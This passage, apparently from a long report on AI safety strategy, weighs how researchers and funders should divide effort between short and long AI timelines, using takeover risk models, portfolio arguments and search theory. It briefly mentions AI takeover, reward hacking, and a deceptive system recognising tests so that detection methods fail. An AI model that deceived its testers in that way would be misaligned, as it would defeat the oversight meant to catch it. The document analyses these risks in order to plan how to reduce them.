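Taylor and MacAskill distinguish two ways of making the long-term future better. Takeover impact comes from lowering the risk that AI seizes control from humanity. Its size is the reduction in that risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. Trajectory impact comes from improving the future if AI does not take over, for instance by preventing a small group from using AI to stage a coup. Its size is the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding takeover.

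The newsletter edition of the note, Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, gives a formula for the total. With slightly simpler symbols, it is:

ΔEV = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

P is the chance of avoiding AI takeover. K is the value of the future if humanity avoids it, on a scale from 0 (the value of a future after takeover) to 1 (the best future humanity could achieve). The subscript 0 refers to the default outcome, and 1 to the outcome with the extra effort. The part before the plus sign is takeover impact, and the part after it is trajectory impact. The formula is simplified by assuming that nobody can improve the future after an AI takeover.

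All four quantities can change with the arrival date. Greenblatt's case for short timelines is mostly about P₁ − P₀, how much effort reduces the risk. Taylor and MacAskill add K₀, which matters because a future without an AI takeover could still go badly. A pandemic or a war between great powers could kill billions, or a handful of people could come to control most of the world's resources. AI-written propaganda could leave societies unable to reason well, and people could commit permanently to values they chose in a hurry.

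### How the date affects the value of success

A later arrival would probably help with most of these dangers, mainly because takeoff would be slower. AI can speed up its own development by writing better software, designing better chips or expanding chip production. Better software takes effect fastest, and AI will probably automate it first, so an early takeoff would rely mostly on software and move quickly. Also, if each improvement in AI is difficult and expensive, the arrival will be late and the takeoff slow. A slow takeoff gives institutions more warning and more time to use AI on the problems. Taylor and MacAskill think this helps most with dangers that nearly everyone would want to prevent if they saw them coming, such as pandemics, and least with the gradual corruption of people's values.

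An arrival in 2035 or 2045 would also leave eight to eighteen more years for progress in science, philosophy and the design of institutions. Governments would have more time to get used to AI tools that could improve their decisions. But the same tools could spread misinformation and help more people build biological weapons, so Taylor and MacAskill only weakly expect wider use to be a benefit.

But Taylor and MacAskill also expect China to have more influence if AI arrives late. Today's leading projects are in the West and the United States controls much of the supply chain for advanced chips, but Chinese companies could catch up over two decades. A late takeoff is also more likely to depend on chip production, and China may be better at expanding industry quickly. In his own Forethought essay, Ord adds that American export controls may have backfired by 2035 because they gave China thirteen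 years to build its own chip industry. Taylor and MacAskill consider a Chinese lead a disadvantage because they think extreme concentration of power is more likely under an authoritarian government.

If superintelligence (AI far beyond human level) arrives late, a dangerous period could also last longer. AI may make engineered pandemics easier to create years before superintelligence can help prevent them, and each extra year in between adds some risk of disaster.

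### The estimate, factor by factor

To weigh these considerations against each other, Taylor and MacAskill each guessed four probabilities for each of three dates. They assumed that nearly all the expected value lies in futures close to the best possible one, and that humanity is very unlikely to reach such a future unless it clears four hurdles over the next century. Each probability in the table assumes that there is no AI takeover and that humanity has cleared the hurdles in the rows above. They set the probability of reaching a near-best future after clearing all four hurdles to 1 for every date, because they had no strong view on how it would vary.

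| | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | Taylor, 2045 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 | MacAskill, 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
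| Product, as published | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
| Product, recomputed | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

Extreme concentration of power means that fewer than twenty people control roughly all the world's resources. Taylor built her figures from the chance that one country gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. For 2027 she gave China a 10% chance of such a lead and the United States 85%. She put the risk of extreme concentration at about 50% under Chinese dominance and 22% under American dominance. The total risk is 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.22, or about 24%, which leaves 76%. By 2045 she gave China 50% and the United States 35%, and cut the American risk to 7%. The danger in her estimate therefore comes mainly from an American coup in 2027 and mainly from Chinese dominance in 2045. (Her inputs for 2045 give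 73%, slightly below the 75% she lists.)

The catastrophes in the next row are chiefly wars and engineered pandemics, and they make little difference to the result. Taylor and MacAskill disagree much more about values. Clearing that hurdle requires enough of the people with power to have values that would lead them to the right conclusions after careful reflection. MacAskill's figures are far lower than Taylor's, partly because he gives some weight to the idea that the only people who would qualify are those already sympathetic to utilitarianism, the view that one should do the most good for everyone impartially.

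In the last row, reflection fails if people commit to their values too early, suppress important truths, or pick up persuasive ideas that corrupt their values. Bargaining fails if groups with different values cannot make trades that benefit them all, for example because some resort to threats. Both forecasters think an open society would probably help, and Taylor thinks one is more likely if AI arrives around 2035.

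The published products contain an error. Taylor's factors for 2045 are 0.75 × 0.95 × 0.55 × 0.40, which multiply to 0.157, not 0.14. Her ratio of 2035 to 2045 therefore falls from 1.93 to 1.75. MacAskill's factors for 2045 give 0.042, slightly below the published 0.043, so his ratio rises from 1.58 to 1.62. Someone choosing 2045 over 2035 would need to reduce takeover risk by 62% to 75% more in the 2045 scenario, rather than the published 58% to 93%. The error does not change the ranking or affect the comparison between 2027 and 2035.

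On their published figures, the future is worth 1.29 times as much in 2035 as in 2027 for Taylor, and 1.54 times as much for MacAskill. Their main rule follows from that comparison. A person should favour 2027 only if they can reduce takeover risk by at least 29% more in 2027 than in 2035 on Taylor's figures, or 54% more on MacAskill's. Someone who could cut the risk by one percentage point in 2035 would need to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in 2027 to favour 2027.

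Almost all of the difference comes from values and reflection, the two hurdles that are hardest to estimate. If the chances of clearing them were the same in 2035 as in 2027, the advantage of 2035 would shrink to 4% on Taylor's figures and 6% on MacAskill's. Taylor called her numbers for both "illegible guesses", and MacAskill was particularly unsure about reflection. They also have different reasons for thinking 2045 is worse than 2035. Most of the drop in Taylor's estimate comes from failures of reflection, while most of the drop in MacAskill's comes from a lack of good enough values. The similarity of their final ratios is therefore only weak support for either.

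Taylor and MacAskill acknowledge that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily lead them to rank short timelines highest. They first expected the future to be best on longer timelines, and changed their minds partly after considering how much more influence China might have. They think their most important point is the conceptual one that planners need to consider the value of the future as well as the reduction in risk. The numbers alone are too fragile to support a choice between 2027 and 2035, though they show that a modest advantage in reducing risk may not be enough to decide between them.

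### Why researchers and funders get different advice

The logarithmic model from the previous section helps explain why the same estimate leads to different advice. Suppose total safety work grows by 10% to 25% a year, as the effective altruism community has. Over the eight years from 2027 to 2035, it would become 2.1 to 6 times as large. A year of research done now would have 2.1 to 6 times as much effect on the risk if AI arrives in 2027 as if it arrives in 2035, which is well above the 1.3 to 1.5 times the rule requires. This supports Taylor and MacAskill's advice that experienced researchers should focus on shorter timelines.

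A fund is different because it can grow along with the field. If both grow at the same rate, the fund makes up the same share of the total in 2035 as in 2027, and under the logarithmic model it reduces the risk by about the same amount at either date. The fund then does more good in 2035 because the future is more valuable in that case. A slower takeoff could also allow funders to pay for AI researchers on a large scale.

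The rule compares only leverage, so anyone using it must also weight each scenario by its probability. If 2027 is half as likely as 2035, a researcher would need to reduce the risk 2.6 to 3.1 times as much in the 2027 scenario to justify focusing on it. By late 2026, that scenario also leaves barely a year for work, which rules out anyone not already well placed.

People with identical forecasts can reasonably aim at different dates. In *What timelines to act on*, Oscar Delaney suggests that people in key government posts or at leading AI companies should concentrate on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones. He also notes that many people in the field are still early in their careers and will have more influence if AI arrives later. A calculation that treats every year of a person's work as equal could easily miss this advantage.

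### Improving the future beyond survival

For trajectory impact, Taylor and MacAskill tentatively recommend aiming later still, around 2045. Improvements to the future count only if humanity avoids takeover, which they think is more likely if AI arrives late. By then society will have spent more on safety and learned more, and takeoff will probably be slower. If the chance of avoiding takeover is 50% on short timelines and 90% on long ones, the same improvement is worth 1.8 times as much on long timelines.

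It is less clear whether people could achieve the same improvement. Researchers have only recently begun to analyse AI-assisted coups, or the gradual loss of human influence over society, in any depth, so another decade or two might reveal much better ways to prevent them. But the safety community would probably have less influence over AI projects by 2045, so developers might no longer consider unusual concerns such as the welfare of digital minds. If the community could achieve nothing in projects led by China, and China led in half of the 2045 scenarios, the expected improvement would be half as large, which alone would reduce the advantage from 1.8 to 0.9.

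In the discussion under the Forethought essay, Greenblatt told Ord that the counterargument he found most sympathetic was that much of the field's work should go to improving the future beyond survival, and that such work has more leverage on longer timelines. He did not agree with either claim, though he was very uncertain.

He gave no reasons, but Taylor and MacAskill's estimates show what the disagreement could depend on. If the chance of avoiding takeover is 60%, then with Taylor's value of 0.27 for 2035, raising that chance by one percentage point adds 0.0027 to the expected value of the future, while raising the value of the future by 0.01 adds 0.006, about twice as much. With MacAskill's 0.068, raising the value adds almost nine times as much as raising the chance. Someone who thinks that survival would lead almost automatically to a very good future would see little room to raise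 its value. The two kinds of progress may also differ greatly in difficulty. Nobody has shown how many researcher-years it would take to raise the value of the future by 0.01, so the comparison shows that trajectory work could be important, but not that a funder knows how to do it.

### What an early arrival costs a slow project

Many kinds of work can do a great deal of good but take years to pay off. Ord lists founding a research field or an organisation, building a movement, writing a book, foundational research, a PhD, a major career change, rising through a large organisation or government, and training promising students. Taylor and MacAskill add developing an AI safety community in China, which would take a long time and matter most if China led in AI.

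Ord uses the example of a book to estimate how much value such projects lose because transformative AI might arrive early. A book takes about five years to have a real effect, including time to plan it, find a publisher, write it, publish it and wait for people to read it. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 20%. If the book is worthless when transformative AI arrives first and keeps its full value otherwise, its expected value is about 80% of what it would be without that risk. Ord had once thought there was no time for another book after *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, but after this calculation he found the argument weaker than it had seemed.

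If F is the probability that AI arrives before a project pays off, the project keeps a fraction 1 − F of its value. Even a large change in a forecast can therefore have a moderate effect. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a Redwood Research post about rapid progress in software engineering (SWE), raised its author's probability of fully automated AI research and development by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. A project due to pay off at that date would keep a little over 70% of its value instead of 85%, a loss of less than a fifth. A five-year project would keep only half its value on Greenblatt's forecast, which gives such automation even odds within five years. It would keep even less for anyone who fully accepted the November forecasts of AI Futures Project.

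The calculation suits a book better than a doctoral programme, because a book may do much of its good soon after publication, while a researcher's contribution builds up over a career. With Ord's median of 2038, a student who plans to start useful research in 2031 has about an 80% chance of starting before AI arrives, but only an even chance of having seven years or more to work.

Ord also accepts that immediate work may have more leverage because AI safety is currently neglected, and that this can matter more than the risk of finishing late. Suppose neglectedness multiplies the value of immediate work by n, and F is the probability that a slow project finishes too late. The slow project is then the better choice only if, before accounting for either factor, it is more than n / (1 − F) times as valuable as the immediate work. If n is 2, a five-year project has to be more than 2.5 times as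 valuable on Ord's forecast and more than 4 times as valuable on Greenblatt's.

A slow project can still be the best choice after allowing for timelines, because a person's best option is often several times better than their next. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will remain their best option about half the time once they allow for timelines. He cites Giving What We Can, which he and MacAskill founded in 2009 and whose members pledge to donate part of their income. More than 10,000 people have since joined. He also cites AI governance, a field that Allan Dafoe was trying to found ten years ago and that now has hundreds of practitioners. These cases show that slow projects can grow large, but Ord chose them because they succeeded. A fair estimate of the payoff would also count the organisations and fields that never grew.

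Ord concludes that people working on transformative AI probably undervalue projects that need five years or more. He thinks the wider world prepares too little for its early arrival, but that this community may be betting on an early arrival instead of just hedging against it. He isn't certain, because it is hard to get a full picture of the community's work.

### Working where success is possible

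Someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely on short timelines may have a stronger reason to work on long ones. The essay *Gearing Up for Long Timelines in a Hard World* argues that if alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) is hard and timelines are short, humanity is "probably dead whatever we do". The author therefore prefers to work on scenarios in which alignment is hard but there is time to solve it.

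The author doubts that experiments on current models will tell us much about far more capable ones, because a system that begins to reflect on itself may lose properties that earlier systems had. Half of the plan is therefore to develop a theory of what goes on inside advanced AI systems and how it changes over time. The other half, a backup in case no such theory emerges, is a highly specialised system that could help end the period of greatest danger without anyone having to understand its internals. The author also says this kind of work is a good personal fit, so the choice does not rest only on the argument about timelines.

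Delaney calls the general idea "playing to your outs", after a losing card player who bets on the few cards that could still win the game. If catastrophe is very likely overall, most of the futures in which humanity survives have long timelines. He also describes the opposite case, in which catastrophe is unlikely overall and much of the danger comes from unusually short timelines, so someone trying to prevent it should focus on those.

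However, it would be a mistake to prioritize long timelines simply because most successes happen there. The optimist in the previous section put the chance of success at 50% on short timelines and 90% on long ones. If the two are equally likely, long timelines account for 64% of the successes. But an effort that multiplies the odds of success by 1.1 raises the chance of success about three times as much on short timelines as on long ones. The argument for focusing on winnable scenarios works only when the chance of success on short timelines is very low.

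Few people can be confident that the chance of success on short timelines is so low, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of success is 1% on short timelines and 30% on long ones if alignment is hard, and 40% and 80% if it is easier. Someone certain that alignment is hard should think the same effort has about twenty times as much leverage on long timelines as on short ones. Someone who thinks the two cases are equally likely should think it has only about 1.5 times as much, because success on short timelines is a real possibility if alignment is easier. The argument is therefore much more persuasive for a committed pessimist than for a funder who is unsure.

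A reader of Ord's Forethought essay shared the worry that short timelines leave too little time to solve alignment, but concluded instead that more people should try to delay AI's arrival. The reader thought the field does too much alignment research and too little to lengthen timelines, and so disagreed with Ord that the field already hedges well against AI arriving early. Work to slow AI down competes with research for funding, but it could also make long-term research more valuable by giving it more time to pay off.

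## Spreading effort or backing the best option

Advocates of short timelines and advocates of long ones both ask where an extra year of work would do the most good, but a whole community doesn't have to choose one answer. Many people in AI safety recommend spreading effort across timelines and lines of research, as an investor holds many different shares. Some of the reasons for doing this depend on the comparison with investing, which is misleading. The remaining reasons often support a very different division of effort for a single funder or researcher than for the field as a whole.

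### Covering different assumptions

*Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (Krakovna, 2017) is an early argument for spreading effort. Nobody yet knows how advanced AI will work or what goals it will have, so every safety team has to make assumptions about it. If all the teams make the same assumption and it is false, most of their work may be useless. Krakovna wanted teams to start from different assumptions, accepting that some would be wrong, so that others were more likely to be right.

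She described four ways in which their assumptions differ:

- How closely future AI will resemble current AI. Researchers who expect a close resemblance test current systems, while those who don't try to derive safety from first principles or look for safer designs.
- How abstract a solution should be. To give AI good values, developers could write explicit ethical rules, or they could specify only a procedure for working out what people want.
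- Whether to define a concept directly or let the system learn it from data. One paper tried to define "low impact" by breaking the world down into about 20 billion variables. Another used human feedback to teach a system to do a backflip, which is hard to specify directly.
- How modular AI should be. A modular system consists of separately trained parts, so its developers can limit what each part does and use some parts to check others.

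Krakovna thought researchers were neglecting several of the possibilities. Few studied modular systems or less popular learning algorithms, and few assumed that future AI would be moderately similar to today's. She thought research on harmful side effects should be more abstract, because the field had not yet formally defined a side effect. Research on reward hacking, in which an AI finds unintended ways to score well, was in her view already very abstract and needed more experiments.

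On this view, a project can deserve support because nobody else is exploring its assumptions. Krakovna's example was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose theoretical work was controversial but relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group shared. She also mentioned that grantmakers could keep the field diverse by rejecting weak proposals and holding a lottery among the rest.

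Events since then give the argument some support. Krakovna wrote in 2017, the year researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and her list of neglected assumptions doesn't include systems that learn mainly from human writing. But the human-feedback method in the backflip example later became a standard way to train chatbots, and a field that had worked only on other methods might have been slower to develop it. This one success doesn't show how much effort to put into each assumption. An assumption with a 30% chance of being true deserves more attention than one with a 2% chance, and Krakovna gave no rule for weighing them.

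### Covering different dates

Cotton-Barratt (2017) applied the portfolio idea to timelines in a talk to effective altruists. He described four scenarios and the work that would suit each.

| Arrival, in years from 2017 | Suitable work |
|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | Direct work by people already able to influence AI, since newcomers have no time to train |
| 10 to 25 | Building careers, networks, institutions and academic fields |
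| 25 to 60 | Laying solid foundations for technical safety and governance, since today's leading figures may have retired |
| More than 60 | Building broad institutions that help people of that time deal with problems nobody can predict now |

The 10-to-25-year scenario now covers 2027 to 2042, which includes most of the central dates that forecasters gave in 2026.

Cotton-Barratt found flaws in some simpler strategies. People who do only work that is useful on every timeline would miss good opportunities they would notice only by picturing a particular scenario. People who prepare for the most likely scenario might have more leverage in another. Multiplying each scenario's probability by the leverage people have in it is better, and in theory gives the right result if everyone does it properly and keeps updating. But leverage falls as other people take the best opportunities, and it differs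 from person to person.

He therefore wanted the community to discuss the probabilities, the leverage and the rate at which returns diminish, and then work out an ideal portfolio. Each person could look for gaps between that portfolio and the community's actual work, and fill one that suited their skills. Most projects should still be designed for one main scenario, because this forces the people running them to check that their plan would help in some possible world.

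People who choose work suited to one timeline should also check that it would do no harm in the others. Someone convinced that AI was five years away might want to tell everyone to panic. Cotton-Barratt warned that if AI took 25 years, the public might ignore later warnings because it had heard them before. In his Forethought essay, Ord similarly suggests being less willing to say things that would discredit the field if AI arrived late.

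Ord's proposal is close to Cotton-Barratt's. 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (August 2026), a summary of an interview, calls it "specialisation across a portfolio". Under this approach, governments and the safety community should ensure that somebody is preparing for each plausible date, but no individual has to prepare for all of them. In the full interview, *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord said Greenblatt was right to keep working on short timelines. He also thought it reasonable for someone to spend years rising through government if they had a 50% chance of a senior post by 2035. He thought it would be a mistake for Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, to drop his search for methods that offer stronger guarantees of safety.

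Ord suggested cataloguing the projects people would wish they had started if the world turned out to have another ten or fifteen years. In his volcano example, the town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes within a year. But if the eruption comes in ten years and the town has only that plan, it will have wasted time it could have used to build earthworks to divert the lava.

### Why the analogy with finance fails

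People who favour spreading effort often compare research to investing. An investor who puts everything into one company can lose it all, so a field that puts everything into one line of research seems to take the same foolish risk.

Investors diversify to make their returns more predictable. They accept a lower expected return in exchange, because losing half their savings would hurt them more than gaining the same amount would help. Someone trying to prevent a catastrophe has no such reason to accept a lower expected return. They want the largest expected reduction in the probability of catastrophe, and making that reduction more predictable helps nobody.

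Suppose a safe project is certain to cut the risk by 1 percentage point, while a gamble has a 30% chance of cutting it by 4 points and will otherwise achieve nothing. On average the gamble cuts the risk by 1.2 points, so the people in danger are more likely to survive if the funder takes it, though a cautious funder may dislike the 70% chance of achieving nothing.

The objection removes one reason to spread effort, but it doesn't show that a field should concentrate. Spreading may still produce the largest expected reduction in risk, and the most familiar reason is diminishing returns. The table below compares putting all the work into one direction with dividing it equally between two. It assumes that 10 units of work give one direction a 20% chance of solving a problem, that the other is equally promising, and that the two succeed or fail independently.

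| How a direction's chance of success grows with work | 10 units in one direction | 5 units in each |
|---|---|---|
| As the square root of the work (diminishing returns) | 20% | 26% |
| In proportion to the work | 20% | 19% |
| As the square of the work (increasing returns) | 20% | 10% |

Splitting the work helps only when returns diminish. With proportional returns it does slightly worse than concentrating, because both directions might succeed when one would have been enough. Increasing returns are plausible in a very small field, where a lone researcher has nobody to catch their mistakes, or if a safety method does little good until it is fully mature. AI safety is still small compared with the rest of AI research, so some directions may not have reached the size at which returns begin to diminish. A funder who supported one researcher in each of twenty new directions could easily do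 worse than one who supported the same number across three or four.

Differences in skill are another good reason to spread effort. Cotton-Barratt used the example of Harry, Hermione and Ron, who have three tasks and must do one each. Hermione is the best at all of them, so the best assignment depends on what each person is relatively good at. Splitting up can make sense even when one direction is more valuable than another. Suppose a unit of progress in interpretability is worth twice as much as a unit in theory. One researcher can produce 3 units in interpretability or 1 in theory, and another can produce 1 or 3. If both work on interpretability, their 4 units are worth 8. If each works on what they are better at, the total is 3 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 9.

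### Directions that fail for different reasons

The value of funding two directions also depends on how correlated their successes are. In this illustration, each has a 20% chance of working.

| How the directions are related | Chance of solving the problem |
|---|---|
| Either is enough, and they succeed or fail independently | 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36% |
| Either is enough, but they always succeed or fail together | 20% |
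| The problem requires both, and they succeed or fail independently | 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% |

Suppose two research directions each have a 20% chance of success. If they always succeed or fail together, the money for one of them is wasted. If they are independent and either is enough, funding the second raises the overall chance of success by 16 points, from 20% to 36%. The reason to fund both is strongest when they are independent and both must succeed, because dropping either one reduces the overall chance from 4% to zero. For example, a good method for making AI safe is little use if companies refuse to adopt it.

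Ord's argument for Bengio's work is somewhat similar. Governments may be willing to delay superintelligence by treaty, but they will be more willing if the delay would give researchers time to finish a safer alternative. The treaty would need diplomatic groundwork, and the alternative could need years of research and perhaps a change of approach. Progress on each makes the other more valuable, so a community that worked on only one could lose much of the benefit of both.

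Most rival research directions have partly correlated chances of success. Suppose two directions both rely on the assumption that future AI will resemble today's language models, which has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, each direction has an independent 40% chance of working. Each then has a 20% chance overall, as before, but the chance that at least one works is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.6) = 32%, compared with 36% if the two were fully independent. If the assumption has only a 25% chance of being true, and each direction would then have an 80% chance of working, the chance that at least one works falls to 24%. These numbers illustrate Krakovna's argument that funding both directions helps less the more their chances depend on one assumption.

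The leading AI companies may be in this position. Reed (2026) reports that they all have broadly similar plans for keeping superintelligence under control, and that nobody has a strong argument that the plans will work. If the plans share a flaw, several large safety teams could fail together. Resolution, a new nonprofit, is instead pursuing several neglected research directions.

Some advocates of spreading call for "uncorrelated bets", including work by people with very different worldviews and ideas about evidence. They worry that as money becomes plentiful, grantmakers will overlook good projects that are hard to judge by their usual methods, and they think this will do more harm than funding some bad projects. Independence is valuable, but less so than a reasonable chance of success. If one direction has a 20% chance, adding an independent direction with a 1% chance raises the total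 by only 0.8 points. In the language-model example, the additional direction raises the total by 12 points, even though it shares a doubtful assumption with the first. A project that is hard to evaluate may also depend on the same assumptions as everything else.

### Splitting ten units between early and late arrival

The logarithmic model can also show how a field should divide its effort between timelines. In this illustration, short timelines have a 30% probability and long ones 70%. The field has 10 units of work, and each unit helps in only one of the two cases. If s units go to the short case, the value of the split is, apart from constants that don't affect the choice:

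0.3 × ln(s) + 0.7 × ln(10 − s)

The expected value is highest when one more unit adds the same expected value in either case, so 0.3/s = 0.7/(10 − s), which gives s = 3. The field should put 3 units into the short case and 7 into the long one, in proportion to the probabilities.

Now suppose other people will add 10 units to the long case later if AI has not arrived by then. The long case will end up with 20 − s units, and the best split satisfies 0.3/s = 0.7/(20 − s), so s = 6. The field should still aim for a 30:70 division, but of 20 units rather than 10. The short case gets 6 units and the long case gets 14, of which other people will supply 10.

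The next table shows how much a field loses by choosing the wrong split. Each figure is the share of the original 10 units that the field could give up and still do as well as it would with the wrong split, if it divided the rest perfectly.

| Split, short to long | Nobody adds work later | Others later add 10 units to the long case |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 7 | 0% | 14% |
| 5 to 5 | 8% | 1% |
| 6 to 4 | 17% | 0% |
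| 8 to 2 | 44% | 4% |

Small errors do little harm. A field that didn't know whether others would join later could divide its work equally and lose at most 8%. An 8 to 2 split in favour of short timelines is a serious mistake if nobody later adds work for long timelines, but it is almost harmless if others add 10 units. People who agree on the probabilities can therefore disagree about whether the field is badly unbalanced if they expect different amounts of work to be added later.

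If others will add more than about 23 units, the best choice in the model is to put all 10 present units of direct research into the short case. Others could easily add that much. At the growth rates used earlier, the total amount of safety work done by 2046 would be 4 to 28 times the amount done by 2031. If the 10 units were all the work done by 2031, others would add between 30 and 270 units by 2046.

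However, it assumes that later work can replace present work, which is false for doctoral programmes and other projects that have to start early. For these projects, the 3 to 7 split is a better guide than the 6 to 4 split. Any effort spread across dates should therefore go mostly to them, and much less to direct research that somebody could do just as well in 2035.

A small funder faces a different choice, because it can't set the split for the whole field. Suppose the field has already divided its work 8 to 2 in favour of the short case, and others will later add 10 units to the long case. The next unit is worth 0.3/8 = 0.038 in the short case and 0.7/12 = 0.058 in the long case, so the funder should give the whole unit to the long case. If it instead copied the field's ideal split of 6 to 4, it would give 60% of its money to the short case, which already has too much.

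The funder could keep giving to the long case until it had added almost 7 units. But if ten funders saw the same gap and each separately added one unit, they would add 10 and overshoot, which is a good reason for the collective discussion Cotton-Barratt wanted. The advice also depends on how much work others are expected to add later. If they were going to add more than about 17 units to the long case, the next unit would do more good in the short case, despite the 8 to 2 split. Nobody has measured how the real field divides its effort between timelines, so a funder who wants to correct the split has to estimate both numbers.

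### What high stakes change

High stakes are one of the most common reasons people give for not betting on a single approach to AI safety. Krakovna ended her post by saying that the work was too important for that. Ord points out that even a 1% chance of human extinction amounts to roughly 80 million expected deaths, more than in the Second World War. This is a powerful argument for spending more on AI safety, but it is little help in deciding how to divide the money within the field.

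If two projects reduce the probability of the same catastrophe, the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect how they compare, because it multiplies the value of both by the same factor. A project that cuts the risk by 0.2 percentage points is twice as good as one that costs the same and cuts it by 0.1, whether the catastrophe would kill a million people or everyone.

If the stakes differ moderately between scenarios, the best split of effort changes moderately. MacAskill estimated that success would be worth about 1.5 times as much in 2035 as in 2027. Applying that factor to the long case raises its weight from 0.7 to 1.05, while the short case stays at 0.3. The best split then moves from 3:7 to about 2.2:7.8, or from 6:4 to about 4.4:5.6 if others will later add 10 units.

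Risk aversion can also make the stakes relevant, but only when there are more than two possible outcomes. If the only possibilities are catastrophe and safety, even the most cautious decision-maker should choose whatever makes safety most likely. With a wider range of outcomes, someone who considers extinction far more than ten times as bad as a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity will put extra weight on preventing extinction. That could mean concentrating on the few projects that prevent extinction, so risk aversion doesn't always favour spreading effort.

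### Expected value against regret

Ord thinks many people choose between projects by trying to avoid regret, when they should be trying to do the most good. He imagines spending three and a half years on another book, and transformative AI arriving when the manuscript is finished and the publisher is preparing to print it. He would feel terrible, and someone who pictured that moment vividly might never start the book. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord says people's intuitions seem to depend more on "Is there some chance I feel like a chump?" than on expected value. Yet he estimates that the risk of an early arrival lowers a book's expected value by only about a fifth.

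Decision theory has a formal rule about regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951. The regret of a choice in a given scenario is the difference between the best result available in that scenario and the result of that choice. The rule picks the choice whose largest possible regret is smallest. It is meant for people who have no probabilities for the scenarios.

The two invented projects from the start of the report show how Savage's rule differs from expected value. Tests for current models were worth 4, 1 and 0 if AI arrived in 2027, 2035 and 2045, and the new theoretical field was worth 0, 2 and 4. A funder who pays only for tests has a regret of 4 if AI arrives in 2045, and one who pays only for the new field has a regret of 4 if it arrives in 2027. Dividing the money equally reduces the largest regret to 2, so a funder following Savage's rule would choose an equal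 split.

With probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%, the equal split has an expected value of 1.8, compared with 2.0 for putting everything into the new field. A funder with little faith in the forecasts might accept that small loss. But the rule doesn't use probabilities. If the chance of a 2027 arrival fell to 1% and the chance of 2045 rose to 59%, the expected value of the new field would rise to 3.16, and the rule would still lead to the equal split, with an expected value of 1.8. Anyone willing to say that 2027 is unlikely has a good reason not to use the rule.

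The kind of regret Ord describes doesn't lead to an equal split either. People can easily imagine a ruined book, but they don't grieve over a research field they could have founded, so anticipated regret pushes the AI safety community towards quick projects. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt expected a similar emotion to have the opposite effect, because people who prepared for AI to arrive early risked looking foolish if it didn't. The direction of the error depends on what a community finds embarrassing, so regret is a poor guide to dividing its effort.

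### Running rival approaches together or in sequence

A field that wants several approaches to the same problem must also decide whether to try them all at once. The economist Richard Nelson studied this choice in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Economics of Parallel Research and Development Efforts* (1961). He considered a developer with several possible designs and only a rough idea of how each would turn out. The developer can start several, learn from the early stages, and then continue with the most promising. Starting several is most attractive when the early stages are cheap compared with full development, the developer learns a lot from them, and the initial estimates are unreliable.

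An invented example shows how large the benefit can be. Each of four approaches has an independent 20% chance of being sound. A pilot study costs 1 unit and shows whether an approach is sound, and full development costs 10. Developing one approach without a pilot costs 10 units and has a 20% chance of success. If the funder instead pilots all four and develops one that proves sound, the chance of success is 59% and the average cost is 4 + 0.59 × 10 = 9.9 units. The funder is almost three times as likely to succeed for about the same money. This benefit comes from being able to stop paying for approaches that fail their pilots, not from reducing variance.

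How far this applies to AI safety depends on what a pilot can reveal. If pilots revealed nothing, the four studies would add 4 units to the cost and leave the chance of success at 20%. A pilot of a method for detecting deception can show that the method fails on current models, but not that it will work on a system intelligent enough to recognise the test. Early results are therefore more useful for ruling out approaches than for identifying the one that will succeed, so a funder should be reluctant to drop every alternative to the current leading approach.

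Martin Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) covers searches in which someone investigates options one at a time and can stop whenever they like. Under his rule, the searcher scores each option based on its own cost and possible payoffs, investigates them from the highest score down, and stops when the best result so far is higher than every remaining score. An option that is unlikely to succeed but has a very large possible payoff can be the best one to try first, even if its average payoff is lower, because the searcher can turn to the others if it fails.

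When approaches either solve the problem or don't, and take equally long to try, the rule is to start with the one that costs least per percentage point of success probability. Suppose one approach costs 2 units and has a 20% chance of success, while another costs 10 and has a 50% chance. Trying both in sequence gives a 60% chance in either order. Starting with the cheaper approach costs 10 units on average, because the expensive one is needed only 80% of the time, while starting with the expensive one costs 11. A funder with plenty of time should therefore try the less likely approach first in this example.

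A deadline makes it riskier to try approaches one after another. Suppose two independent approaches each take three years and 3 units of effort, and each has a 20% chance of success. Running both at once uses 6 units and gives a 36% chance of success after three years. Running the second only if the first fails uses 5.4 units on average, but takes six years to give the same chance. If AI doesn't arrive in the first three years but has a 20% chance of arriving in the next three, working in sequence loses 20% of the 16 percentage points that the second approach adds, or 3.2 points. Running both at once avoids that loss for an extra 0.6 units, which is about 5 points per unit, not far below the 7 points per unit from a single approach. If the chance of arrival in those three years is 35%, the gain is more than 9 points per unit.

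Short timelines therefore strengthen the case for trying several approaches at once. A funder who expects AI within five years has good reason to aim most direct research at that period, but will have no time to try a second approach if the first fails.

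## How long research directions take, and whether the work carries over

Research approaches can take anywhere from months to decades, which limits how many a funder has time to try. They vary just as widely in how much of the work would still be useful if AI arrived late and in an unexpected form.

### What each direction must deliver

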